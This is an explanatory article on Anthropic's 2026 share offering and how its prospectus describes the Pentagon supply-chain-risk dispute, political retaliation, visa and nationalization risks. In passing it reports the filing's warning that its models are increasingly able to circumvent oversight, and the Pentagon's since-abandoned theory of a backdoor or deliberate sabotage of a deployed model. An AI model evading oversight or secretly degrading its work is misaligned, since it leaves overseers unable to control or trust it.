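# Anthropic's conflict with the Trump administration and the Pentagon as a risk in its share offering

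## The share offering and the dispute in outline

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco that develops the Claude models. In November 2026 it sold shares to the public for the first time, in the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. For most of that year it was also in open conflict with the Trump administration, especially the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War). US law required Anthropic to tell prospective shareholders about the risks of investing. The risks it named included the Pentagon's finding that the company endangers national security, possible government retaliation for its views on AI safety, and the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

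### The S-1 and its risk factors

Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets. Companies going public generally use Form S-1, and people call the document an S-1. Most of it is the prospectus, which goes to investors and describes the company's business, finances and risks. The rest is exhibits and other supporting papers, which are also public, though few buyers open them.

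SEC staff review an S-1 and can ask for changes, but they do not judge whether the shares are worth buying. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a notice that no regulator has approved the shares or judged the accuracy of the prospectus. The warnings about the Pentagon are therefore Anthropic's own account of its position.

A risk factor is a stated reason why an investment in the company could lose value. Item 105 of Regulation S-K, part of the SEC's disclosure rules, governs risk factors; FindLaw's *(Item 105) Risk factors* has the full text. A company must discuss the material factors that make the investment "speculative or risky", arrange them under headings, and give each risk a subheading that adequately describes it. It must explain concisely, in plain English, how each risk affects the company or its shares. If the discussion runs past 15 pages,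 the company must also put a summary of no more than two pages near the front. The SEC discourages listing risks that could apply to any company, and a company that includes them anyway must put them at the end, under the heading "General Risk Factors".

Item 105 does not require a company to estimate how likely a risk is or to put a dollar figure on it. A reader can therefore learn what might happen and how it would hurt the company without learning whether the company expects it.

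Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding whether to buy. The test goes back to *TSC Industries v. Northway*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about what shareholders need to know before they vote, and the SEC's chair, Atkins (2026), still cites it in *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*. An improbable event can be material if it would do enough damage. This matters in a government dispute, where the worst outcomes may be both unlikely and very expensive.

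Until 2020 the rule covered a company's "most significant" risks. The SEC's *Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020), which took effect on 9 November that year, changed this to "material" risks and added the two-page summary and the separate heading for generic risks. The agency wanted documents that were easier to read, with less repetition and less immaterial detail. It expected companies to fit their warnings more closely to their own circumstances, according to the National Law Review, and thought the sections might get shorter.

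This probably did not work, since in February 2026 Paul Atkins was again looking for ways to narrow the disclosures. In a speech covered in Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026), he spoke of companies that "catalog nearly every conceivable contingency to guard against hindsight litigation". A company that leaves out a risk may be sued if the risk comes true, while adding another paragraph costs almost nothing. Law firms also publish drafting guides, such as Cooley's *Risk Factors*, which probably helps explain why so many of these sections sound alike. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the AI industry, called S-1s mostly "repetitious boilerplate", though he thought some parts matter.

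The mere presence of a risk factor is therefore weak evidence that a company is worried. Readers can learn more from how specific the warning is. Gizmodo found that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and went public in June 2026, had warned in its prospectus that exploitative images from its chatbot, Grok, might damage its reputation or drive away users and advertisers. Few other companies would need to write that. A quarrel between one government department and one supplier over the supplier's terms of use is just as specific. Almost any company could warn that it depends on its chief executive, so the value of that warning as evidence depends on its details.

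### From confidential draft to trading

Anthropic took its first formal step towards the offering on 1 June 2026, when it confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC. Four days earlier, it had announced a private funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Confidential submission lets the SEC's staff comment before the public sees the filing. Anthropic's announcement of the submission gave no price or number of shares, and described going public as an option that would depend on market conditions. The next day, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that Anthropic could be one of three American companies to go public that year at more than $1 trillion, which no company had done on a US exchange.

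Details of the confidential draft prospectus reached the press before it was published. Gizmodo, drawing on CNBC, reported that Anthropic was being open with would-be investors about the public backlash against AI, and Reuters reported on the draft on 29 September and again on 2 October. Anthropic could still change the draft at that point, so the wording in these reports may differ from what investors eventually received.

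The public version followed on 26 October. In it, Anthropic applied to list on Nasdaq under the ticker ANT, and left blanks for the price and the number of shares. This was a preliminary prospectus, with a notice on the cover that the information was incomplete and might change. Anthropic could not sell shares until the registration statement became effective. By law that happens 20 days after filing unless the company postpones it. Anthropic used the cover page to postpone it until the SEC was ready to act, as companies nearly always do. Anthropic and its banks began the roadshow, the round of meetings at which they pitched the shares to investors, 15 days after the public filing, the minimum gap SEC staff want.

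Anthropic meanwhile amended the filing, adding third-quarter results on 2 November. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported revenue of $17 billion, slower growth and a return to an operating loss. On 10 November, the day the roadshow began, the company added the number of shares, 825 million, and the price range, $70 to $78 each. *AI: Anthropic Puts a Price on Its IPO* (Parekh, 2026) calculated that this range valued the whole company at $1.26 trillion to $1.4 trillion, with a fifth of the shares meant for individual investors. The plain-English rule matters most for those buyers, who have no analysts to read a prospectus for them. A week later, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) kept the same terms and added that Nasdaq had approved the listing. The risk factors now started on page 30, compared with page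 26 in October.

Demand was stronger than those terms implied. On 18 November the SEC declared the registration statement effective, and Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83, five dollars above the top of the range, and raised the number of shares on offer to 980 million. Using the share count behind Parekh's figures, $83 a share values the company at about $1.5 trillion. Buyers had by then had more than three weeks to read the political warnings, but the price reflects everything investors think about the company, so it does not show how much, if at all, they discounted the shares because of the Pentagon dispute.

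Trading began on 19 November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the offering raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. The total then rose because the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) used an option to buy another 147 million shares. When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) reported a total of 1.127 billion shares sold for about $93.5 billion. About $91.6 billion of that went to the company and the rest to selling shareholders. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of stock at the same price in a private sale alongside the offering.

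As of early December 2026, the offering is complete, and the risks in the prospectus fall on people who already own the shares. The shares closed their first day at just over $97, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, while the main US indexes were at seven-month lows. Five days later they had dropped below the offer price, as Reuters reported in CP24's *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026) gives a close of $91.88 on Friday 4 December, up 11% in a day, which implies a close just under $83 the day before. EconoTimes is a minor site, however, and its figures may be wrong. These swings occurred in a nervous market for AI stocks generally and don't measure the political risk.

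### What the new shareholders control

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, which means it must by law balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the public purpose in its charter. In its S-1, Anthropic describes that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

This gives the board some legal room to accept lost sales in the dispute for the sake of that purpose. The voting arrangements in the S-1 give the board and the founders more room. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of the directors. On other matters put to stockholders, a company that the seven co-founders set up holds one special share with 50.1% of the votes. The stock that the seven technology companies bought has no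 vote, except where the law requires one. Investors who think the fight with the Pentagon is bad business therefore cannot outvote the people conducting it, though they can sell their shares.

### The conflict in dates

Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in February 2026 over two limits that the company sets on military use of its models: no mass domestic surveillance and no fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, which restricts the use of its products in government work. In June, about two weeks after Anthropic submitted its confidential draft, the Commerce Department placed one of the company's models under export controls, which limit who may receive a technology. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against the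 decision. On Sunday 14 June Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, posted that his department had kicked Anthropic out of its building "forever". The next day the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models. Observers were already linking the dispute to the share sale. "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk," the cloud-computing analyst David Linthicum said in the Fortune article. Courts ruled in the dispute in August and September, and Anthropic published its S-1 in October.

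## What the filing tells investors about politics and the Pentagon

Anthropic's political warnings are part of a very long list of risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compared the length of the risk factors in several technology companies' IPO filings. Anthropic's were the longest at 69,800 words, which would take most people more than four hours to read. The quantum-computing company Quantinuum came second with 50,400 words, and Meta had 15,600.

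Comparing the length of Anthropic's risk section with Meta's exaggerates how unusual Anthropic is, because Meta went public in 2012, as Facebook, when these sections were generally shorter. S-1s are also so repetitive that length is a poor guide to the number of separate risks. Much of Anthropic's list has nothing to do with Washington. The company warns, for example, that its models are getting better at circumventing oversight, and that it has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing while its customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. Mowshowitz drew ten main takeaways for readers who already knew the company, and none concerns the Pentagon.

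The headings of his review show roughly where the dispute appears in the filing. "Supply Chain Risk" appears twice. The first is between headings on computing capacity and staff, and could just as well be about chip supplies as about the Pentagon. The second is between a heading about lawsuits and regulation and one called "We're Too Safety", so the Pentagon case is probably among the legal and regulatory risks.

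Journalists took their quotations from the October version, so the final wording may differ in places.

### Being singled out

In its broadest political warning, Anthropic wrote that the political environment, its engagement with policymakers and its public positions on AI regulation and safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes this sentence from a report by Maria Curi of Axios.

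The word "disproportionate" matters because action against one AI developer gives its rivals an opportunity, whereas a rule that binds every developer raises everyone's costs and leaves the competition between them roughly unchanged. Nearly every large company warns that new rules could raise its costs, but Anthropic, according to Axios, told investors that it could face enforcement that competitors in a similar position might not.

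Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*, quoted Anthropic's warning that it could be "disproportionately or selectively targeted by particular governmental bodies". This could include investigations, enforcement, licensing restrictions, and immigration or visa actions against its staff. Politico's account, which Stanciuc summarized, adds selective application of rules and worse treatment in government contracts.

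An investigation would cost Anthropic money and take up executives' time even if it found nothing, and some customers may prefer to wait until it is over. Licensing restrictions could block sales directly, as export controls can. Worse treatment in contracts would reduce the company's government revenue, and perhaps also its sales to companies that want their suppliers to be on good terms with the government.

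Anthropic described nearly all of these risks as things that could happen, but it said it had already drawn criticism. In a passage that Politico quoted, it wrote that its positions, values, advocacy and executives' statements "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures". A month before the filing, for example, Trump had attacked Amodei in a social media post, calling him a "perfect little angel".

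In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, over risk factors that described security failures as something that might happen, when the company had already found one. Anthropic's warning about government contracts comes closest to this problem. Worse treatment was already more than a possibility by the time of the filing, since Trump had said in February that he had directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Someone who read only the general political passage could think that nothing had happened yet. However, Anthropic describes the Pentagon designation and the court case elsewhere, so the filing as a whole does not hide them.

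### Visas

Anthropic warned in the filing that its political engagement could bring "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel", and the warning got headlines of its own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026) notes that the filing identifies no completed visa action and gives no number of staff who might be exposed.

Rahman found a partial answer to the second point in government data. Between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, US immigration authorities approved 219 people to work for Anthropic on H-1B visas, which let American employers temporarily hire foreign workers for specialized jobs. This is only a rough measure of the exposure, because some of those people may have left the company and other employees may hold different visas. Still, losing even a few senior researchers could hurt Anthropic, whose main asset is the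 people who build its models.

Anthropic separately warned that immigration policy could "restrain the flow of professional and technical talent" and make it harder to recruit and keep staff. Such policies would hurt its competitors too. The administration has already imposed a $100,000 fee on certain H-1B petitions. A federal judge later blocked that fee, and the administration has since proposed one of $103,265. It also wants to end the 60-day grace period in which foreign workers who lose their jobs can stay in the country.

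There is some evidence that the government is willing to act against individual companies, which makes the targeted version of the visa warning more plausible. Rahman reported that it had suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other technology firms from the labor certification program, a key step towards a green card for some foreign workers. He did not report that politics was behind the suspensions, so they show that the government can act against particular employers, but not that it does so to punish their opinions. The warning therefore describes something the government could do but, as far as the filing shows, had not yet done to Anthropic.

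### No mention of Trump, and no change of course

Anthropic does not name Trump or his administration in these warnings. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes Axios, which noted this but thought that "the subtext is clear".

Leaving out Trump's name probably means little. The phrase "influential political figures" also covers members of Congress, state officials and the next president, and shareholders may still own the stock after Trump leaves office. Anthropic also had an obvious reason to be tactful, since it was selling shares to the public while several federal agencies had decisions to make about it. Investors did not need the name to understand the risk, because the company told them which parts of the government it was in dispute with.

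Anthropic told investors that it had backed political groups and spoken out on AI policy, that this behavior contributed to the risk, and that it expected to continue. Most risk factors describe things a company would avoid if it could, such as lawsuits, hacks and recessions.

Investors should therefore not assume that Anthropic will stop speaking out to improve its relations with Washington. The word "expects" does not commit the company, and it could still soften its tone or spend less on politics, but the board and the founders would make that decision.

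### The Pentagon case and the customers

The warning about the Pentagon is more concrete because the supply-chain risk designation was already in place, and Anthropic was fighting it in court when it filed for the offering. According to Nolan, the company warned that the fight could cause "significant reputational harm" regardless of how the litigation ends, and that customers might delay buying its products or not buy them at all.

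The filing presents the dispute as past and ongoing, but harm to the business as something that "could" follow. Winning in court would not remove that risk, partly because people will remember that the government applied the label even if a court cancels its legal effect. As Rahman noted, the government normally reserves the label for organizations in adversary countries, and Anthropic is the only American company to have received it publicly.

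Anthropic could also lose sales while the case remains in court. A district court largely sided with the company in August, a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic then asked for a full-court rehearing. Because switching AI suppliers takes work, a cautious customer might choose a competitor now to avoid having to switch later. Even a complete victory would not bring back those sales, at least not quickly.

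Winning the litigation would remove the restrictions on Anthropic and might reassure some of the customers who were waiting, but it would not eliminate the risk to investors.

The company had sounded much more relaxed in the spring. On 5 March, the day after Anthropic received the Pentagon's formal letter, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that "the vast majority of our customers are unaffected". He argued that the designation plainly applied only when customers used Claude as a direct part of their Pentagon contracts, so a defense contractor could keep using Claude for everything else.

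The two statements are compatible. Amodei was describing who legally falls under the designation, and the risk factor is about how customers might behave. A company with no military contracts can still be nervous about a supplier the government calls a danger to national security, especially if it hopes to win such contracts.

The two documents also had different purposes. In March, Anthropic wanted to stop customers from leaving, which was a reason to make the problem sound small. In a prospectus, the fear of shareholder lawsuits is a reason to make it sound large, so neither statement is a neutral estimate. Some of the change in tone may also reflect a worse situation, since the export controls and the defeat in the appeals court came between March and October.

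### What the draft had already revealed

Before the public filing came out, reports in early October on the confidential draft had described a very similar warning about customers. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), Anthropic had written that the government's actions and attitudes towards it could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and harm its reputation. The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the risk extended to the company's partners.

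Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their cloud services, and all three do business with the US government. If one of them became less keen to promote Claude, Anthropic could lose customers who have no opinion about the dispute.

Some coverage presented the warning as fairly normal. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) noted that companies routinely warn about policy changes, particularly if they are government contractors. The News International made the same point and cited SpaceX, whose IPO filing also discussed fostering strong relationships.

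Anthropic's warning resembles the one contractors give when they say they depend on good relations with the government, but it is more serious. Those contractors are warning that they might lose a relationship they still have. Anthropic had already lost much of its relationship with the Pentagon, and it warned that the damage could spread to private customers who have nothing to do with defense.

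The substance of this warning seems to have stayed the same between the draft and the public version. Accounts of both mention revenue, customers and reputation. Accounts of the draft emphasize the government's attitude to Anthropic, while the passages journalists quoted on 26 October also cite the company's own advocacy as part of the cause. The draft could have included that point too, since news stories about a confidential document pick out only a few lines.

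### The open federal matters

Anthropic also listed its unresolved business with Washington. Stanciuc's summary of the list has five items, and they are at quite different stages.

- **The supply-chain risk designation.** This was in force when Anthropic filed, and the company's request for a full-court rehearing was pending.
- **Export controls.** By October the risk was that the June controls could return.
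- **A Federal Trade Commission inquiry.** The commission enforces competition and consumer protection law.
- **The White House framework for AI models before release.** This concerns what happens before a developer puts a new model on the market.
- **Antitrust scrutiny of Anthropic's deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom.** This is only a possibility. Anthropic said that the deals could attract scrutiny, not that a case existed.

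Not everything on the list can fairly be read as retaliation. The designation is the clearest candidate, since a federal court has called the government's actions retaliatory, although the appeals panel let the designation stand. Questions about the deals with cloud companies predate the dispute. The Federal Trade Commission was studying Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google in 2024, under President Biden, and it would have reason to look at such arrangements even without the dispute.

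The potential damage also varies widely among these items. The designation mainly affects work for the Pentagon, apart from any effect on the company's reputation. Export controls can affect commercial customers who have never dealt with the military. A delay before release could be costly because a model may lead the field for only a few months. A challenge to the computing deals would affect Anthropic's ability to run its models at all. Google and Microsoft have especially close ties to Anthropic because they are also among the companies that bought stock alongside the public offering.

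Several parts of the government are involved, so a settlement with the Pentagon would not remove every risk on the list. It might improve relations with other agencies, but the Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission would still make their own decisions. A week before the midterm elections, Bonifacic (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better* that he thought the company was right to worry about its regulatory future. The list supports his view in that it includes several possible sources of trouble, but it does not show how likely any of them is to cause it.

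### Nationalization

The most extreme political outcome is a government takeover of the company. Nolan put "possible nationalization" next to the Pentagon fight in a heading about the filing's political risks. The phrase refers to something that could happen, not to a reported attempt.

Two weeks later, Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, suggested that Anthropic may have left out a risk of this kind, namely that the government might seize control of the company for much less than the $1.4 trillion it hoped to be worth.

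As Porcaro described the law, federal, state and local governments can take private property, including corporate stock. The Fifth Amendment requires them to pay "just compensation" but otherwise doesn't limit what they can take. In his simplest example, a company has 100 million shares that trade at $2 each. The government takes all of them, pays the shareholders $200 million, and controls the company. The shareholders might then argue in court that the price was too low.

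A takeover of Anthropic could wipe out shareholders' money if the price were low. At a fair price, they would lose only the chance of further gains. But if government pressure had already pushed the shares down, compensation at the market price would lock in that loss unless a court corrected for it.

Nolan and Porcaro seem to disagree about whether Anthropic warned investors about nationalization, but Porcaro said only that the risk "may be missing", and he was asking about something narrower. Most likely, Anthropic mentioned nationalization in general terms but did not discuss a seizure at a discount. Porcaro also linked to an amended version of the filing, while Nolan was writing about the original, so a change in the text could explain the difference too. That seems less likely, because a company gains very little by deleting a warning mid-offering.

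## What the company and the Pentagon each say the dispute is about

The dispute behind these warnings began over one contract term. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic wanted to rule out two uses even if they were legal. The two sides still disagree about whether this was ever a security problem.

### The contract and the two restrictions

American defense and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024. Much of what is known about the relationship comes from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California that largely favored Anthropic. The court treated nearly all of the history as undisputed, meaning the government did not contest it, although some of it, including the account of a key meeting, comes from Anthropic's own staff.

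From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Another Pentagon agency granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

Anthropic had already loosened its usual rules for the military. By January 2026, its policy for Pentagon work permitted uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets with no human involved.

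Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these restrictions. It also could not directly see how the military used the model, so it might never have found out about a violation. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the monitoring could not block anything.

The military relied on Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, according to Amodei (2026) in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* reported that the armed forces used Anthropic's models in the Venezuela and Iran operations.

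### How the talks broke down

In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new in-house AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two.

On 9 January Hegseth extended the demand to all AI companies, ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. His memo included a section subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Up to this point the Pentagon was treating Anthropic the same as its competitors. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI all agreed to lawful-use terms.

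Amodei negotiated mainly with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Between 4 December and 4 March they exchanged emails and draft contract language, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it preferred one. Both sides were also arguing in public. Amodei published a long essay in January that called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. Hegseth said his department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

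The two men met on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, gave the court an account of the meeting that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department.

He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

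Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. A little over an hour before the deadline, Trump posted that he was directing every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately. Hegseth then announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reports that he called the decision "final" and allowed six months for a handover to another provider.

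Hegseth's decision may not have looked final to his own negotiator, Michael. A source told Axios that Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal just as Hegseth posted. In Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026), the same source said the deal would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of data bought from data brokers about Americans, including their locations, web browsing and personal finances. The account comes from one anonymous source, who may have favored one side. If it is right, surveillance was still an obstacle in the last minutes of the talks.

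Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter the next day. On 5 March the Pentagon announced that the label was "effective immediately" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic read the letter as much narrower than the post. Taken literally, the post's ban on commercial activity would have stopped Nvidia, which does business with the military, from selling Anthropic the chips it needs to survive. The department then canceled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the appeals case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

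### The administration's case

Trump's post was mostly insults ("Leftwing nut jobs"), but it contained a serious constitutional argument. He wrote that Anthropic was trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution", and that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander in chief and the leaders he appoints. Neither voters nor Congress can replace the chief executive of an AI company, whereas voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law or cut off funding.

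Hegseth similarly demanded "full, unrestricted access" to the models for "every LAWFUL purpose" in his X post, which Nguyen (2026) reproduced in *Defense secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. He also accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", as quoted in SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*.

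Michael made the case more calmly, telling CBS News that the restrictions were unnecessary because federal law and Pentagon policy already barred the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Beyond that, he argued, people have to trust the military "to do the right thing".

A veto could cause trouble even if the supplier never meant to use it. It isn't obvious how many people an agency has to watch before surveillance counts as "mass", or how little a human has to do before a weapon counts as "fully" autonomous. An unsure officer might have to consult lawyers, or even the supplier, in the middle of an operation. If every AI company wrote its own list of forbidden uses, the military would also have to track which rules applied to which system.

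The administration also argued that depending on such a supplier was dangerous in itself. Hegseth wrote that American troops would "never be held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". When an appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, similarly called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", Fox News reported in *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

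The Pentagon did depend on Anthropic, which was the only one of these companies approved for use in classified settings until xAI won approval in the last week of February. Michael later admitted that relying on one model had been a mistake, "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), he gave the example of a military that had depended on Google's Gemini and then watched it fall behind. This is a good argument for buying from several companies, but a weaker one for declaring one of them a threat to national security.

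Some officials were also angry about how Amodei refused. Axios reported that they saw his February statement as an appeal to Anthropic employees upset about Venezuela, and to engineers at rival companies who might feel the same way. They worried that it would make other AI companies harder to deal with, and thought he should have refused more quietly. Their reaction is understandable in a negotiation, but it made the government's position harder to defend in court, where Anthropic argued that it had been punished for speaking.

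### Anthropic's case

Amodei conceded more to the Pentagon than the angry exchanges suggest. In his February statement he wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation. He supported partially autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, and said that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense".

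He objected that current AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power those weapons. A language model can make strange mistakes, and nobody can take back a strike on the wrong target. He cited the risk to American troops as well as to civilians. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

Anthropic would have much less reason to refuse on this ground if models became reliable enough and the military had the oversight and guardrails that Amodei thought were missing.

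The argument about surveillance is different because it gets stronger as the models improve. Amodei pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. One record usually reveals little, but powerful AI could automatically combine millions of them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, and do so on a huge scale. He thought such surveillance may be legal only because the law has not caught up, so a promise to follow the law would not prevent it. In his emails to Michael, he also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

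Anthropic also said that the government was punishing a domestic company for refusing a contract term. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) called the designation a dangerous precedent for any American company that negotiates with the government. Anthropic did not claim a right to the Pentagon's business. In March, Amodei offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost, with help from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the transition required and the government allowed.

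He also called Hegseth's two threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. But a product can be essential while its supplier is unreliable, which is a serious problem for an army. The two threats make sense together if the problem was the company's refusal, but much less sense if the Pentagon thought that someone had tampered with the software or soon would. In that case, it would hardly want to force the company to provide more of that software.

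### Who decides what the military may do with a model

The disagreement was about whether a supplier may add its own limits to those set by law. Neither side was asking for permission to break the law. According to the district court's March *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the Pentagon said that it must decide what its AI tools can safely do, and Anthropic said that the government must agree to the two limits if it wanted the product. The court called this a public policy question and declined to choose between the two positions, but it said that the Pentagon could decide which AI product to use.

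The remaining option is the ordinary commercial one, in which the seller sets its terms and a buyer who rejects them goes elsewhere. The administration's argument about vetoes is strongest when the military already uses a system and cannot quickly replace it, and much weaker before a contract is signed, when the Pentagon can decline the terms.

Michael's claim that existing rules already covered both uses is probably the weakest part of the administration's case. The government can legally do what Amodei described in his example of purchased data, and Axios' source said the Pentagon wanted to keep that option. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and for senior officials to review certain systems. It does not ban autonomous weapons outright, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policies.

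If the rules really prohibited everything Anthropic was worried about, promising not to do those things would have restricted the Pentagon very little in practice. It could still have refused on principle, to avoid encouraging other suppliers to ask for promises too.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the morning of 27 February that he shared Anthropic's red lines. Within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks. NPR's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had sought similar protections but later had to amend its agreements, and that Altman regretted rushing a deal that "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Scientific American, however, wrote that OpenAI had initially accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility and then hastily added the surveillance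 limits that Anthropic had wanted.

The Pentagon was apparently willing to accept some limits on surveillance from a different company. One possible explanation is that a clause restating current law leaves the government to interpret it, while Anthropic wanted to forbid things that might be legal. Another, which could also be true, is that by then officials were too angry with Amodei to give him anything.

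Congress could also settle the matter by writing the limits into law, which would satisfy the principle that elected officials should decide. Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate subcommittee for defense spending, called the limits themselves "commonsense policies" and condemned the designation in his office's *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026).

### A security problem or a refusal

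The Pentagon's written justification for the label was a four-page memo by Michael. Much of it depended on the idea that Anthropic could use a backdoor to interfere with its models after the military had installed them. The government backed away from this in court and, according to the district court, conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI model.

The government's remaining argument was that officials could not trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models, because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and its criticism of the Pentagon's views.

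A military customer can reasonably care about trust in a developer, because nobody can fully inspect a large language model. The customer has to rely to some extent on the company that trained it, and has to do so again with each new version. A developer that strongly objected to some use could, in principle, train a model to do that job badly.

But there is little sign that the Pentagon feared sabotage. It had cleared Anthropic for classified work while both restrictions were in place, and it recorded no supply-chain risk from the company before 2 March, three days after Hegseth's announcement. Hegseth did not say at the 24 February meeting that the models were unsafe or insecure. Just after the government acted against Anthropic, the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract with it and wrote that "we are very close here". That is hard to explain if the Pentagon suspected sabotage, but makes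 sense if it thought Anthropic might still give in.

The appeals court was more sympathetic to the Pentagon, but it too connected the label to the refusal. In an April order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges said a refusal by Anthropic had prompted Hegseth's determination. In September a majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of his job. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the label had "ample support". The judges' disagreement over the label's legality is therefore partly about whether a refusal like this one can count as a security risk.

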